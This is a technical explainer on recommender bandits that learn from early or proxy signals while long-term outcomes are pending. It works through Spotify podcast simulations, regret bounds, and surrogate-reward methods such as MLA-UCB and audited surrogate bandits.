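A listener either returns on a given day or doesn't, so the noise in a single trace can't follow a normal distribution. McDonald and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the filter estimates a show's average over many listeners, and averages of many independent values are approximately normal even when the individual values are not. If 5% of listeners return on day 30, the number who return in a sample of 1,000 is approximately normally distributed and usually falls between 36 and 64. In a sample of ten, the approximation is poor because there is a 60% chance that nobody returns.

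Using the same V for every show causes another error, because the noise variance of yes-or-no data depends on the rate. It is about 0.02 for a rate of 2% and 0.16 for a rate of 20%. A V averaged over all shows is too small for shows with high return rates, so the filter gives their early data too much weight. It gives too little weight to early data from shows with low rates. The error matters most when a show has few listeners, since the noise is small in a large sample.

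A newer approach replaces the normal distributions with a sequence model trained on past items to predict each user's response from earlier responses. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) applies this to click data. The model generates possible responses from users who haven't seen an item yet, and the bandit uses the completed data to estimate how good the item might be. In a simulation, this performed almost exactly as well as Thompson sampling with the correct prior.

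The model can also take headlines as input, which gives it information about a new article before anyone has seen it. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) adds user features. In both papers, the response arrives soon after the recommendation, so the method would need some adaptation for 60-day traces.

### New shows that differ from the old ones

The prior treats a new show as a random draw from the same population as the older ones. But a six-part drama released one episode a day might have a very good first week and almost no listeners in the eighth week. In the two-outcome example, its early average might be 1 and its late value −1. The filter would forecast a late value of 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.85, and the early data would not reveal the mistake.

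When the late average of −1 from 300 listeners arrived, the estimate would fall to about −0.55, and data from more listeners would bring it closer to −1. The filter can therefore correct a bad forecast, unlike a system that learns only from a fixed early proxy. But the correction takes two months, and by then the system may have recommended the show to many people.

One remedy is to fit a separate prior for each group of shows. Categories such as comedy and news may be too broad for this, because shows in Spotify's data varied much more within categories than between them, though some categories were stickier than others. Smaller groups contain fewer shows to learn from. If Spotify divided its 200 shows into ten equal groups, the 20 profiles in each could vary around their average in at most 19 independent ways, although a profile has 59 days. If Σ were estimated with simple averages, it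 would give most other patterns zero probability, and no amount of data on a new show could change that. McDonald and colleagues used a single prior for all 200 shows in their bandit experiments.

The model also assumes that people who try a show in its first week behave like those who try it later. But if a celebrity launches a podcast, the first listeners may be fans who return every day, while later listeners are just curious. More data from the fans would make the forecast more precise but no more accurate for later listeners. A feature for whether a listener already follows the host would address part of this problem.

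The relationship between early and late listening can change as well. *Nonstationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* considers systems that change about as fast as their outcomes arrive. By the time a complete outcome is available, the system has already changed, so a learner that waits for it can't keep up. Early signals solve this problem if their relationship to the long-term outcome stays the same while everything else changes.

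For podcasts, this means the same prior can be used as shows change, provided that first-week engagement still predicts second-month engagement in the same way. If Spotify started promoting shows again three weeks after people discovered them, that relationship could change, and Spotify would need about two months to collect complete traces for a new prior. The published test covers only a short gap, since its later shows came out within about half a year of the earlier ones.

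### Early signals that creators can inflate

Creators may also deliberately change the relationship between early metrics and later outcomes. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes video producers who study which early metrics a recommender uses and design the cover and first three seconds to raise them. Its toy model assumes that all the additional mass-produced videos score just well enough to pass the platform's early trial. In that model, if the amount of new content triples, good videos make up only about 7% of the top recommendation pool.

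Creators can act on their beliefs about an algorithm even if those beliefs are wrong. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) cites research showing that many creators think likes and comments lead to wider promotion, and that some may produce clickbait as a result. In interviews for *The Pin of Shame* (2025), creators described displaying inappropriate comments prominently, partly because they hoped the controversy would make the algorithm promote their content.

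None of this evidence concerns podcasts, and it is harder to fake a week of return visits than to design an eye-catching first three seconds. But a publisher who knew how the filter worked could release an episode every day for two weeks and then switch to one a month. In the two-outcome example, raising the early average from 0 to 1 this way would raise the late forecast by 0.45, even if late listening didn't change.

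Refitting the prior would reduce the benefit of such tactics, but it would also harm other shows. Suppose manipulation adds as much variation to early results as the real differences between shows do, and is unrelated to late results. The correlation between early and late results would fall from 0.6 to about 0.42. Even unlimited early data would then leave the late outcome with a variance of 0.82, up from 0.64. The system would have to give less weight to every show's early results, so it would take longer to recognise a good show whose publisher had not inflated them.

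## Exploring new items while outcomes are pending

The *Impatient Bandit* algorithm combines the Bayesian filter with Thompson sampling to decide which shows to recommend while their outcomes are pending. The uncertainty in each show's forecast helps determine how often the system recommends it.

### The algorithm step by step

Zhang and colleagues divide time into days, each with its own batch of users. The algorithm works as follows:

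1. Give every new show the prior fitted to older shows.
2. When a user arrives, draw one possible 59-day profile for each show from that show's posterior.
3. Convert each profile into a reward by adding up its daily return rates.
4. Recommend the show with the highest reward, then repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh draws for the next user.
5. At the end of the day, collect every result that has just arrived, which includes the first results from today's users, the second from yesterday's, and so on.
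6. Update each show's posterior with these results and start the next day.

Ordinary Thompson sampling has the same steps but keeps a posterior only for the reward, so it can't use a result until the reward is complete.

In the two-outcome example from the previous section, suppose the reward is the late outcome. Show A's early outcome has averaged 1 across 300 listeners, so its late outcome has a mean of 0.45 and a variance of 0.73. Nobody has tried show B, so its late outcome still has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For one user the draws might be 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B, so the system recommends B. For the next they might be 1.1 and −0.3, so it recommends A. Over many users, A gets about 63% of the recommendations and B about 37%, which are also the probabilities that each show is the better one.

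### Why the draws are random

A common alternative to Thompson sampling is an *upper confidence bound* (UCB) rule, which adds a margin for uncertainty to each item's forecast and recommends the item with the highest total. This also favours items that the system has little data on. But the rule is deterministic, so it recommends the same item to everyone until the forecasts or margins change. McDonald and colleagues argue that this makes UCB rules less robust to delay, because they rely on rapid updates to vary their recommendations.

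Suppose the margin is two standard deviations. Show A scores 0.45 + 2 × 0.85 = 2.16 and show B scores 2.00. If A's early average stays at 1 as more people listen, its mean rises towards 0.60 and its standard deviation can't fall below 0.80 without late results, so its score rises to about 2.20. The rule therefore recommends A to everyone for seven weeks and collects no data on B. Thompson sampling sends more than a third of the first day's users to B, and their early results arrive a week later.

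Random draws can also waste recommendations. Suppose both shows have a very large number of early listeners, with an average of 1 for A and 0 for B. Their late outcomes have means of 0.6 and 0, each with a variance of 0.64. Thompson sampling still gives B about 30% of the recommendations, each with an expected loss of 0.6. Those recommendations add almost no information, because the system already has enough listeners to judge B once their late results arrive. Thompson sampling makes them anyway because it treats all uncertainty the same way, even when only waiting will reduce it. A learner that planned ahead could recommend A to everyone until the late results arrived.

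### The value of progressive feedback

How much the algorithm gains from partial results depends on how well they predict the reward. Zhang and colleagues measure this with the *Value of Progressive Feedback*, or VoPF:

VoPF(t) = I(mean reward; all results by day t | complete results by day t)

I stands for *mutual information*, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is the reduction in uncertainty about a show's mean reward when the system adds partial results to the complete ones it already has. With normal distributions, the formula simplifies to a ratio of two variances:

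VoPF = ½ × ln(variance using complete results only ÷ variance using all results)

The definition assumes that every user so far received the show, so the VoPF depends on the shows and their listeners, not on the algorithm's recommendations. A company can estimate it from past data and use it to compare possible early signals before running a bandit.

In the two-outcome example, the variance is 1 before any late results arrive and 0.73 with early results from 300 listeners. The VoPF is therefore ½ × ln(1 ÷ 0.73) = 0.16. The bound on regret is proportional to e^(−VoPF), which is the square root of 0.73, so the early results reduce the bound to about 85% of its value without them. If the correlation between the early and late outcomes were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the variance would fall to 0.39 and the bound to about 63%.

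Zhang and colleagues also give a closed formula for a two-outcome case, but it doesn't change with the number of recent users. Their derivation updates on only one recent user's early result. With 300 recent users, the printed formula would put the bound at 99.8% instead of 85%, as if early results were almost worthless. If *k* people have only an early result, *N* people have both, ρ is the correlation, and σ² is the noise variance relative to the variance between shows, the ratio of variances should be:

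Variance using all results ÷ variance using complete results only = 1 − ρ²*k* ÷ (*k* + *N* + σ²)

This assumes, as they do, that the noise in the two outcomes has the same correlation as the shows' true values. The table gives the square root of this ratio when σ² is 100.

| People with only an early result | People with both results | Bound with correlation 0.6 | Bound with correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
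| 30 | 0 | 96% | 90% |
| 300 | 0 | 85% | 63% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 80% | 44% |
| 300 | 300 | 92% | 81% |
| 300 | 3,000 | 98% | 96% |

Partial results are most valuable before any complete ones exist. Once 3,000 people have complete outcomes, partial results from another 300 add very little. With Spotify's fitted prior, eight days of data from unlimited listeners would reduce the bound to 71%, and a month of data to 22%.

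### What the regret bound guarantees

The bound limits the expected regret per user on day *t*:

Regret ≤ e^(−VoPF(t)) × σ × √(2*K* × ln *K* ÷ (σ²/τ² + *N*)) + rounding error

- σ² is the variance of individual rewards among people who receive the same show. Noisier outcomes take longer to learn from.
- *K* is the number of shows. It appears because each user's response gives information about only one of them. If the system could see how every user would respond to every show, this factor would be 1.
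- ln *K* allows for uncertainty about which of the *K* shows is best.
- *N* is the number of people whose outcomes are complete, across all shows.
- τ² is the variance of the shows' true mean rewards. The ratio σ²/τ² is the number of complete outcomes that the prior is worth, which is 100 in the example.
- The rounding error comes from a small change to the algorithm. Instead of drawing separately for each user, this version calculates each show's share and assigns almost exactly that share of the day's users to it. The error in any share is at most *K* divided by the number of users per day, or 2 percentage points with 200 shows and 10,000 users.

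If partial results are useless, the VoPF is zero and the formula becomes an ordinary bound for Thompson sampling with delayed rewards.

The bound is very loose early on. With 200 shows, σ² = 100, τ² = 1 and no complete outcomes, it allows a regret of 46 standard deviations, or 39 after the 85% reduction. Picking a show at random would lose only 2.75. Without partial results, the bound doesn't fall below 2.75 until about 28,000 people have complete outcomes. It therefore doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will do well in its first two months, when partial results matter most. It is more useful for predicting how much regret should fall as early signals improve, which simulations can test.

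A second result separates the regret due to waiting from the regret due to exploring. If partial results are useless, the upper bound on average regret over *T* days includes an extra term, (delay ÷ *T*) × τ × √(2 ln *K*), where *K* is the number of shows and τ is the standard deviation of their stickiness. This term disappears if the first day's results predict the reward perfectly. With 200 shows, a standard deviation of 1.5 days and a 60-day delay, it is about 2.4 listening days per user over the first 120 days. The term doesn't depend on the number of users, so more traffic can't reduce it.

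The hardest part of the proof is accounting for data that the algorithm doesn't collect. The VoPF assumes that everyone received the show, but Thompson sampling may have recommended it to almost nobody. Zhang and colleagues show that the missing data does little harm. The algorithm gives a show few recommendations only when that show is unlikely to be the best, so an inaccurate forecast for it rarely changes the decision.

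The guarantee also requires the prior to be correct and each result to arrive on schedule. In practice, the delay can depend on the outcome. For example, unhappy subscribers may cancel within days, while satisfied ones take months to show that they will stay. *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (2026) studies this harder problem, though its experiments use images of digits and simulated feedback.

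### Simulations

Zhang and colleagues first tested the theory on synthetic data with 25 daily outcomes, whose average was the reward. The correlation between a show's true values on different days was 0.01, 0.16 or 0.64. They compared the Impatient Bandit with Thompson sampling that waited for complete rewards, and gave both the correct prior. The advantage of using partial results grew with the correlation, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two algorithms' regrets closely followed the VoPF over time. This supports the bound's prediction about early signals, though the bound's absolute values are far too high.

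Partial results helped somewhat even when the days were almost uncorrelated, because the reward includes them. Observing a show's true values for 20 of 25 unrelated days leaves only a fifth of the variance in the 25-day average. Partial results would not help in this way if the reward depended only on the last day.

They then used real listening histories from Spotify, with 200 podcast shows and 10, 50 or 200 users a day. Whenever an algorithm recommended a show, the simulation picked one of that show's past listeners at random and revealed that person's activity day by day. There were four learners, all using Thompson sampling and the fitted prior:

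| Learner | What it learned from |
|---|---|
| Day-two proxy | Whether the listener returned the next day |
| Delayed | The total after 60 days |
| Progressive (the Impatient Bandit) | Each day's activity as it arrived |
| Oracle | The full 60 days, immediately |

The progressive learner had much less regret than the delayed learner over the first 60 days, and only slightly more than the oracle. The delayed learner began to improve when its first complete outcomes arrived. The day-two learner's regret kept growing at a roughly constant rate, which suggests it had converged on the wrong shows.

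Until day 60, the delayed learner had no data and the same prior for every show, so it chose at random. The day-two learner used next-day returns, which were available almost immediately, but it accumulated about as much regret over that period.

In a second simulation, 60 shows were available at a time, and each day a new one replaced the oldest. After 340 days, the progressive learner had less than half the regret of either the delayed or the day-two learner. The delayed learner did as badly as the day-two learner or slightly worse. Each show left after 60 days, just before its first complete outcome arrived, so the delayed learner never had data on a show it could still recommend. It was in effect choosing at random, so the progressive learner had less than half the regret of random choice.

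That is an extreme case, since real podcasts remain available after two months. The simulation also needed 400 shows, the total number in Spotify's dataset, so it probably included the 200 that the researchers used to fit the prior. This would favour the progressive learner somewhat.

Both podcast simulations left out some of the difficulties of a real launch. Every recommendation led to a first listen, whereas most real ones don't. Sampling past listeners at random removed any difference between a show's first fans and its later audience. Traffic was also very light, with an average of only 60 listeners per show in the first 60 days even at 200 users a day. More listeners are still useful at that scale, so these tests provide little evidence of how much a platform loses by continuing to explore when it already has plenty of early data.

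Zhang and colleagues also compared Thompson sampling with *sequential elimination*, which recommends all remaining items equally often and drops an item when its probability of being the best falls below a threshold. Both methods used the Bayesian filter. The simulations used the two lower correlations and tested elimination with thresholds of 1% and 4%. Thompson sampling did at least as well as elimination with the better threshold, and did better when the correlation was 0.16.

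If three shows have 60%, 35% and 5% chances of being the best, elimination with a 4% threshold gives each a third of the traffic, while Thompson sampling gives the weakest show 5%. Elimination also needs a threshold that suits the size of the catalogue. With 200 new shows, each starts with a 0.5% chance of being the best, so even the 1% threshold would rule them all out immediately.

### Rewards that arrive in parts

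The Impatient Bandit has to learn its prior from older shows. *Multi-Armed Bandit Problem with Temporally-Partitioned Rewards* (Romano, Agostini and colleagues, 2022) avoids the need for a prior by assuming that the reward arrives in fairly even parts. Its main example is a playlist of 20 songs. A listener can reach four levels in each song, from starting it to finishing it, so each song contributes at most 4 to the reward and the whole playlist at most 80.

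They call this property *α-smoothness*. It requires that the waiting period divide into α equal blocks, that no block contribute more than 1/α of the maximum reward, and that the blocks be independent. For the playlist, α is 20. Under this assumption, the lower limit on long-run regret is α times smaller. Without it, partial rewards don't improve the best possible guarantee, because the entire reward might arrive at the last moment.

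One of their algorithms, TP-UCB-FR, fills in the missing parts of each reward with zeros and widens its margin for uncertainty to compensate. A listener who has scored 18 in the first five songs counts as 18 out of 80 until more of the reward arrives. In a test on synthetic data, this approach did worse over the first 7,000 recommendations than waiting for complete rewards, then overtook it. A second algorithm, TP-UCB-EW, estimates each block separately and adds the estimates. It does better early on but has a weaker long-run guarantee.

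They tested both on listening data from six Spotify playlists, with 100,000 simulated recommendations. TP-UCB-FR had a regret of 25,367, compared with 56,473 for a UCB rule that waited for complete rewards. But a standard UCB rule that received every reward immediately had a regret of 47,368, so the delay accounted for only about 9,000 of the 31,000 difference.

The likely source is the assumption that the blocks are independent, which lets the algorithm use a much smaller margin for uncertainty. If a listener scores either 0 or 80 with equal probability, the standard deviation is 40. If each of 20 songs independently scores 0 or 4 with equal probability, the standard deviation of the total is about 9, and the variance is one-twentieth as large. Real listeners' scores aren't independent, because someone who enjoys the first five songs is more likely to enjoy the sixth. The Impatient Bandit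 relies on this kind of relationship to forecast later days from earlier ones.

### When early signals cannot help

Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, ask when an early signal helps a learner that starts with no data at all. In their model, each recommendation leads immediately to one of *S* *states*, such as skipping a show or finishing an episode. The state then determines the delayed outcome, and the recommendation has no further effect of its own. With *K* items, *T* recommendations and a delay of *d* recommendations, the regret grows roughly as follows:

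| What each state is worth | Regret |
|---|---|
| Can change arbitrarily | √((*K* + *d*) × *T*) |
| Follows fixed probabilities | √((*K* + min(*S*, *d*)) × *T*) |

The first rate is the same as with no early signal. If finishing an episode leads to regular listening this month but not next month, a learner that sees who finished still has to wait for the outcome. A stable relationship between states and outcomes makes the signal useful. The way recommendations lead to states can change arbitrarily without affecting either rate.

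Because *d* counts recommendations, it is very large on a busy platform. A service that makes 1,000 recommendations a day and waits 60 days has a delay of 60,000. With 200 shows and ten states, the second rate is about 17 times lower than the first. But if the team describes each first session with 16 yes-or-no signals, there are 65,536 possible states, which is more than the delay, and the theoretical advantage disappears. More detailed states are more likely to capture the whole effect of a recommendation, but the learner has to estimate the value of each one.

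For each state, MetaBIO waits for real outcomes until it has seen at least *d* of them. After that, it immediately uses an estimate of the state's average outcome. In a simulation with a delay of 100, its advantage over a learner that ignored states shrank as the number of states rose from 4 to 12. With 14 states and a delay of 4, it did worse than that learner. A second version, MetaAdaBIO, avoids this problem by ignoring states until the accumulated delay is large enough to justify using them.

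Learning the value of each state also adds an initial loss of about *d* × √*S*. In the worst case, the early signals start to help only after roughly *S* full delays, or 600 days for ten states and 60-day outcomes, which is far too slow for a new podcast. Historical data can remove most of this loss, and Spotify's fitted prior plays a similar role. The filter also assumes that later days depend linearly on earlier ones, so it doesn't need a separate state for each of the more than 500 quadrillion possible combinations of 59 days of yes-or-no activity.

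### When tastes change faster than outcomes arrive

Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, give the example of a service that recommends books. A book's popularity can change suddenly, but the probability that someone who downloads it will read it stays the same.

Their algorithm uses a recent window of data to estimate how often people download each book, and the whole history to estimate how often downloads lead to reading. Suppose people read 40% of the books they download. If a book's download rate jumps from 10% to 30% this week, its estimated reading rate rises from 4% to 12% before anyone who downloaded it this week has opened it. Like a UCB rule, the algorithm then adds a margin for uncertainty to its estimates of both the download rate and the share of downloads that lead to reading.

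A learner that doesn't use downloads has to wait through the delay again after every change. Vernade and colleagues simulated 8,000 recommendations with three sudden changes and delays of up to 1,000 recommendations. At the longest delay, such a learner could go without results from current conditions for 1,000 recommendations in each of the four periods, or half of the test. Their algorithm beat the standard methods at every delay. When delays were long, even a UCB rule given the exact time of each change failed to learn.

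The algorithm's weakness is that it uses the same 40% for every book, so a book with a striking cover and a dull first chapter gets as much credit per download as one that people finish. In surrogate index terms, it assumes that the recommendation affects the final outcome only through the download.

Vernade and colleagues tested what happens when this isn't true. In a simple case with no delay and no changes, two actions had average rewards of 0.70 and 0.42. They then made the signal random some of the time, and in those cases the average reward was 0.1 for the first action and 0.9 for the second. When this happened 10% of the time, the first action was still better and the algorithm did well. At 30%, the true averages became 0.52 and 0.56, so the second action was slightly better. The signals still favoured the first, and the algorithm failed to learn that the second was better, while an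 ordinary UCB rule that ignored the signals succeeded.

When the model was wrong only a small part of the time, the algorithm clearly beat the methods that ignored signals, even with a delay of 500 and changing conditions. When the model was wrong half the time, none of the methods learned. Using an imperfect signal can therefore be better than waiting for outcomes that would be out of date by the time they arrived.

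## Exploring when the proxy may be biased

The algorithms in the previous section need a fairly stable link between early signals and the long-term outcome. Offline checks like those of Lee and colleagues can catch a proxy that ranks the logged arms backwards, but the log doesn't include new items, and a proxy that works for most items may still overrate a new one. Several recent bandit methods address this by collecting some true outcomes during learning. They use the true outcomes to estimate the average correctly and the proxy to reduce noise in that estimate.

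Suppose a video app wants to recommend the videos that satisfy people most. It measures satisfaction by asking viewers to rate a video from 0 to 10 straight after watching. To avoid annoying people, it surveys only 100 of every 1,000 viewers, chosen at random, but it knows how long all 1,000 watched. Ranking videos by watch time would favour videos that hold people's attention without satisfying them. Ranking them by the survey alone would be unbiased but slow, because an average of 100 answers is noisy and the app would have to wait for more.

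### Correcting an average

Suppose the surveyed viewers of one video give it an average score of 6.4. They watched for 5.5 minutes on average, while all 1,000 viewers averaged 5.0, so the survey happened to reach people who watched longer than most. Among those surveyed, each extra minute goes with 0.4 more points. The app can use this to remove some of the luck:

Corrected average = average score − slope × (average minutes of surveyed viewers − average minutes of all viewers)

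Here that gives 6.4 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 6.2.

A bias in the proxy cancels out. If autoplay added three minutes to everyone's watch time, the two averages would be 8.5 and 8.0 minutes, and the difference would still be 0.5. If the app switched from minutes to seconds, the slope would shrink by a factor of 60 and the correction would stay the same. A clickbait video's average watch time of 9 minutes doesn't raise its corrected average either, because the correction only compares viewers of the same video. Even a proxy that ranked all the videos backwards wouldn't bias the corrected averages.

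The gain depends on the correlation ρ between proxy and outcome among people who saw the same item. With *n* true outcomes and *N* extra proxy readings, the variance of the corrected average, relative to using the true outcomes alone, is approximately:

Relative variance = (1 − ρ²) + ρ² × *n* ÷ (*n* + *N*)

With 100 survey answers, 900 extra readings and a correlation of 0.7, this is 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.1 = 55.9%. The corrected average is as precise as an ordinary average of 179 answers. Even unlimited proxy readings would only raise this to 196, because they can't reduce the uncertainty from the part of people's satisfaction that watch time doesn't predict. With a correlation of 0.3, the same 900 readings would make the corrected average only as precise as an ordinary average of 109 answers.

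Correlation across users is the right measure here because the proxy no longer determines the ranking. The earlier examples of clickbait and push notifications showed that this correlation is poor evidence that a proxy ranks items correctly.

### MLA-UCB

In *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, Ji, Pan and colleagues (2026) build a bandit algorithm called MLA-UCB around this corrected average. Their proxy is a machine-learning model's prediction of the reward, and the model's predictions for a pool of earlier users serve as the extra readings. Each pull of an arm reveals both the prediction and the true reward for that user.

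The model doesn't need any information about the items. Some people give everything a high score, and a model trained on users' past scores can predict this. For a given user, it predicts the same score for every video, so its predictions can't show which video is better. But if a new video's first viewers happen to be generous scorers, the correction lowers the video's average accordingly.

Like other UCB rules, MLA-UCB picks the arm with the highest estimate plus margin for uncertainty:

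Upper bound = corrected average + *q* × (√(*s*² ÷ (*n* + *N*)) + √(*Z* × *r*² ÷ *n*))

- *s*² is the variance of the true outcomes, and *r*² is the variance that remains after using the proxy to predict them.
- *Z* is usually just above 1. It rises if the users with true outcomes have an unusual average proxy, since the correction then relies more heavily on the estimated slope.
- *q* is a multiplier from Student's *t*-distribution, which allows for having estimated the variances from limited data. It grows slowly as the bandit makes more recommendations.

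The algorithm estimates all of these from the data, so nobody has to specify the size of the bias or the strength of the correlation in advance. It pulls each arm four times at the start to get its first estimates.

The margin shrinks less easily than the variance. It adds two square roots, and the first uses the full variance of the outcomes, which makes the margin conservative. The table compares it with the margin from 100 true outcomes alone, using the same multiplier, a correlation of 0.7 and *Z* = 1.

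| Extra proxy readings | Variance of the estimate | Margin for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 56% | 103% |
| 9,900 | 51% | 81% |
| 99,900 | 51% | 75% |

With 900 extra readings, the estimate is much better but the margin is slightly wider, so the bandit would explore about as much as before. The margin becomes narrower than before only with more than about 1,100 readings. This is rarely a problem when the readings are predictions, which take very little compute to produce.

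With enough readings, and when the arms are close in quality, long-run regret is multiplied by roughly 1 − ρ², so a correlation of ρ = 0.7 cuts it by about half. Ji and colleagues prove that no algorithm that does well on every problem of this kind can improve on their long-run rate. The proof assumes that outcomes and predictions follow a joint normal distribution, though they also give a version for large batches of users that doesn't need this assumption.

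In one simulation with five arms, the best arm had the lowest average proxy, so a learner that maximized the proxy would have avoided it. MLA-UCB still had less regret than an ordinary UCB rule over 1,000 rounds, provided it had at least 500 extra readings per arm and the squared correlation was above 0.1.

They also tested it on part of the KuaiRec dataset that records how 1,411 users responded to nearly all of 3,327 short videos. The arms were 20 videos, and the reward was the *watch ratio*, the time a user spent watching divided by the video's length. They trained the prediction model on the other videos, as a platform would have to for new items. The squared correlation between predictions and rewards averaged only 0.073, and regret fell roughly in proportion, which would be about 7%. Ji and colleagues found a larger squared correlation, 0.146, in a second study on choosing between language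 models, and regret again fell roughly in proportion.

The benefit can be modest, because the correction makes predictions safe to use but no more informative. In the video result, predictions for unfamiliar videos carried little information about individual viewers, so 100 true outcomes combined with the corrected predictions were about as informative as 108 true outcomes alone.

The correction also protects against only one kind of bias, and it assumes that the people with true outcomes and the people in the larger pool come from the same population. If the pool consists of last year's users, who watched for a minute less on average, the correction will treat that difference as chance variation in the sample. In the survey example, this would lower the corrected score by almost 0.4 points. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a larger historical pool makes this assumption less plausible.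 An app can avoid the problem by taking its extra readings from current viewers of the same video.

### Deciding which outcomes to buy

The app in the example surveys people at random, but some answers are more useful than others. Someone who left after three seconds probably didn't enjoy the video, while someone who watched to the end may have loved it or regretted the time. *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (Lee and Kosorok, 2026) describes the Audited Surrogate Bandit, which uses this difference. It recommends an item, observes the proxy, and then decides whether to collect the true outcome. It can collect at most *B* true outcomes over *T* recommendations.

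The bandit starts with several candidate policies, such as different recommenders, and learns which is best. Each policy has a weight that rises with the evidence in its favour, and the weights determine how likely the bandit is to follow each policy's choice for the next user. The bandit allocates its budget based on two quantities.

*Decision relevance* measures how much an outcome would help in comparing the policies. If every policy would show this user the same video, the user's answer doesn't help compare them, so the relevance is zero. Suppose one policy has 90% of the weight and would choose video A, while another has 10% and would choose video B. Ignoring a small amount of added exploration, an outcome for A has a relevance of 1 and an outcome for B a relevance of 9. The bandit shows B only a ninth as often, so each answer about B must count for more. The chance of a survey is proportional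 to relevance, so on average the app collects about as many answers for B as for A, unless the chance for B reaches its limit of 100%.

*Remaining uncertainty* is the typical error in predicting the outcome once the proxy is known. Suppose half of a video's viewers leave early and half stay, and satisfaction now runs from 0 to 1. The prediction is typically off by 0.1 for those who leave and 0.3 for those who stay. If relevance alone would give everyone a 10% chance of a survey, the bandit shifts this towards 5% for those who leave and 15% for those who stay. The expected number of surveys is the same, but the part of the variance that depends on who gets one falls by 20%. A team that gave everyone an equal chance would need 25% more surveys to get the same reduction.

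If the bandit simply averaged the answers it bought, it would overrepresent people who stayed. To prevent this, it replaces each outcome with *corrected feedback*:

Corrected feedback = prediction + (*Q* ÷ chance of buying) × (true outcome − prediction)

*Q* is 1 if the bandit obtains the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the bandit predicts a satisfaction of 0.6 for someone who would answer 0.3, and surveys them with probability 15%. Without a survey, the feedback is 0.6. With one, it is 0.6 + (0.3 − 0.6)/0.15 = −1.4. The average is 0.85 × 0.6 + 0.15 × (−1.4) = 0.3, which is the true answer, even though the prediction was twice as high.

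This is the doubly robust correction from offline evaluation, applied to one recommendation at a time. It is correct on average for any prediction because the system sets the chance of buying the true outcome, and so knows it exactly. A bad prediction makes the feedback noisier. In the example, a prediction of 0.35 would have given feedback of either 0.35 or about 0.02, instead of 0.6 or −1.4.

Real surveys complicate this because people can ignore them. Suppose half of viewers are satisfied and half aren't, but 40% of the satisfied viewers answer compared with 20% of the others. Two thirds of the answers will then be positive. The formula doesn't correct for this difference in response rates, because it only accounts for how the app chooses whom to ask. The method also assumes that measuring an outcome doesn't change later outcomes, which may be false if frequent surveys annoy people. Both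 problems are smaller if the company can measure the outcome without asking the user, for example by having an expert review the recommendation.

### What a limited budget costs

For *K* items and *M* policies, Lee and Kosorok show that regret relative to the best policy grows no faster than this, apart from constants and logarithmic factors:

√(*K* × *T* × ln *M*) × (1 + √(*T* ÷ *B*))

The last factor depends on the budget. It is 11 if the bandit obtains 1% of the outcomes, 3 if it obtains 25%, and 2 if it obtains them all. Cutting the budget from 100% to 1% therefore makes the bound 5.5 times as large. The √(*T* ÷ *B*) part is provably unavoidable in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors.

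Dividing the bound by *T* gives a bound on the average regret per recommendation, and the part due to the budget becomes √(*K* × ln *M* ÷ *B*). That part depends on how many outcomes the bandit collects, regardless of traffic. An app that surveys 10,000 people can expect to learn about as much from them whether it has a million viewers or a hundred million, although the larger app applies what it learns to more recommendations.

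Seeing the proxy before deciding whether to obtain an outcome can help much more than the 20% in the example. Lee and Kosorok construct an extreme case with two items, where the outcome is the same for both unless a rare event occurs. The proxy reveals whether the event has occurred but not which item is better. Suppose the event happens once in 2,000 recommendations, and the bandit can obtain 1,000 outcomes over a million recommendations. If it must decide before seeing the proxy, it has at least a 50% chance of never obtaining an informative outcome, and its worst-case expected regret is at least 125. If it can wait for the proxy, it obtains the first informative outcome and has an expected regret of at most 0.5. Waiting doesn't help, however, if the outcome is equally hard to predict after every value of the proxy.

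Another test of the method used the KuaiRec dataset. In each of 22,417 rounds, the bandit used nine policies to choose one of five videos for a user. The proxy was whether the user played the video for more than seven seconds. The outcome, observed only when the method requested it, was the watch ratio, capped at 1. The comparison method also used decision relevance and corrected feedback but ignored the proxy when choosing which outcomes to request.

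The proxy reduced regret most clearly when the budget allowed the bandit to observe 4–8% of outcomes. At 2%, the bandit could observe 448 outcomes, but it used 346 of them in its first 346 rounds to get started, leaving only 102 to allocate. With budgets near 24%, both methods observed so many outcomes that the choice between them mattered less. At some budgets, the proxy reduced regret during learning, but the final policies were about equally good.

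This supports choosing surveys after seeing the early signal, at least for some budgets. It provides less evidence about biased proxies. Both methods corrected their feedback, so the comparison doesn't show how much harm an uncorrected proxy would have done. The proxy and the outcome also came from a single viewing of a video, so they were much more closely linked than a click and a listening habit. The reported error bars cover the algorithm's random choices on this one dataset, not how much the results would vary with other users.

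### Keeping the proxy in a separate learner

In the methods above, the proxy describes a user's response to the item they were shown. A prediction model can also estimate how the user would have responded to other items. This could speed up learning considerably, but there is no true outcome to check those estimates against.

*Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) studies this for a system that chooses which language model should answer each query. The reward is the answer's accuracy minus a penalty for its cost. After each choice, the system sees the true reward for the chosen model and predicted rewards for several related ones. With ten models and predictions for four others each time, perfect predictions would reduce the main part of the regret bound to about 45% of its usual size.

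They compare two ways of using the predictions. The *coupled* method subtracts an estimate of each arm's bias from its predicted rewards, then trains one model on true and predicted rewards together. The *decoupled* method runs an ordinary bandit that sees only true rewards alongside a copy of the coupled method. It chooses between their recommendations at random, gradually giving more weight to the learner that appears to be doing better. If the predicted rewards are uninformative, the decoupled method is meant to fall back on the ordinary bandit.

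This table shows the average reward on SPROUT, a benchmark for choosing between language models, at three levels of cost penalty. All three methods use linear models, and the ordinary bandit is a standard UCB rule.

| Method | Low penalty | Medium penalty | High penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bandit | 0.758 | 0.656 | 0.611 |
| Coupled | 0.723 | 0.602 | 0.541 |
| Decoupled | 0.772 | 0.663 | 0.627 |

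Mixing the predicted rewards with the true ones did worse than ignoring the predictions, while keeping the two separate did slightly better. But with neural networks instead of linear models, mixing them did better than separating them at the low penalty (0.756 compared with 0.743).

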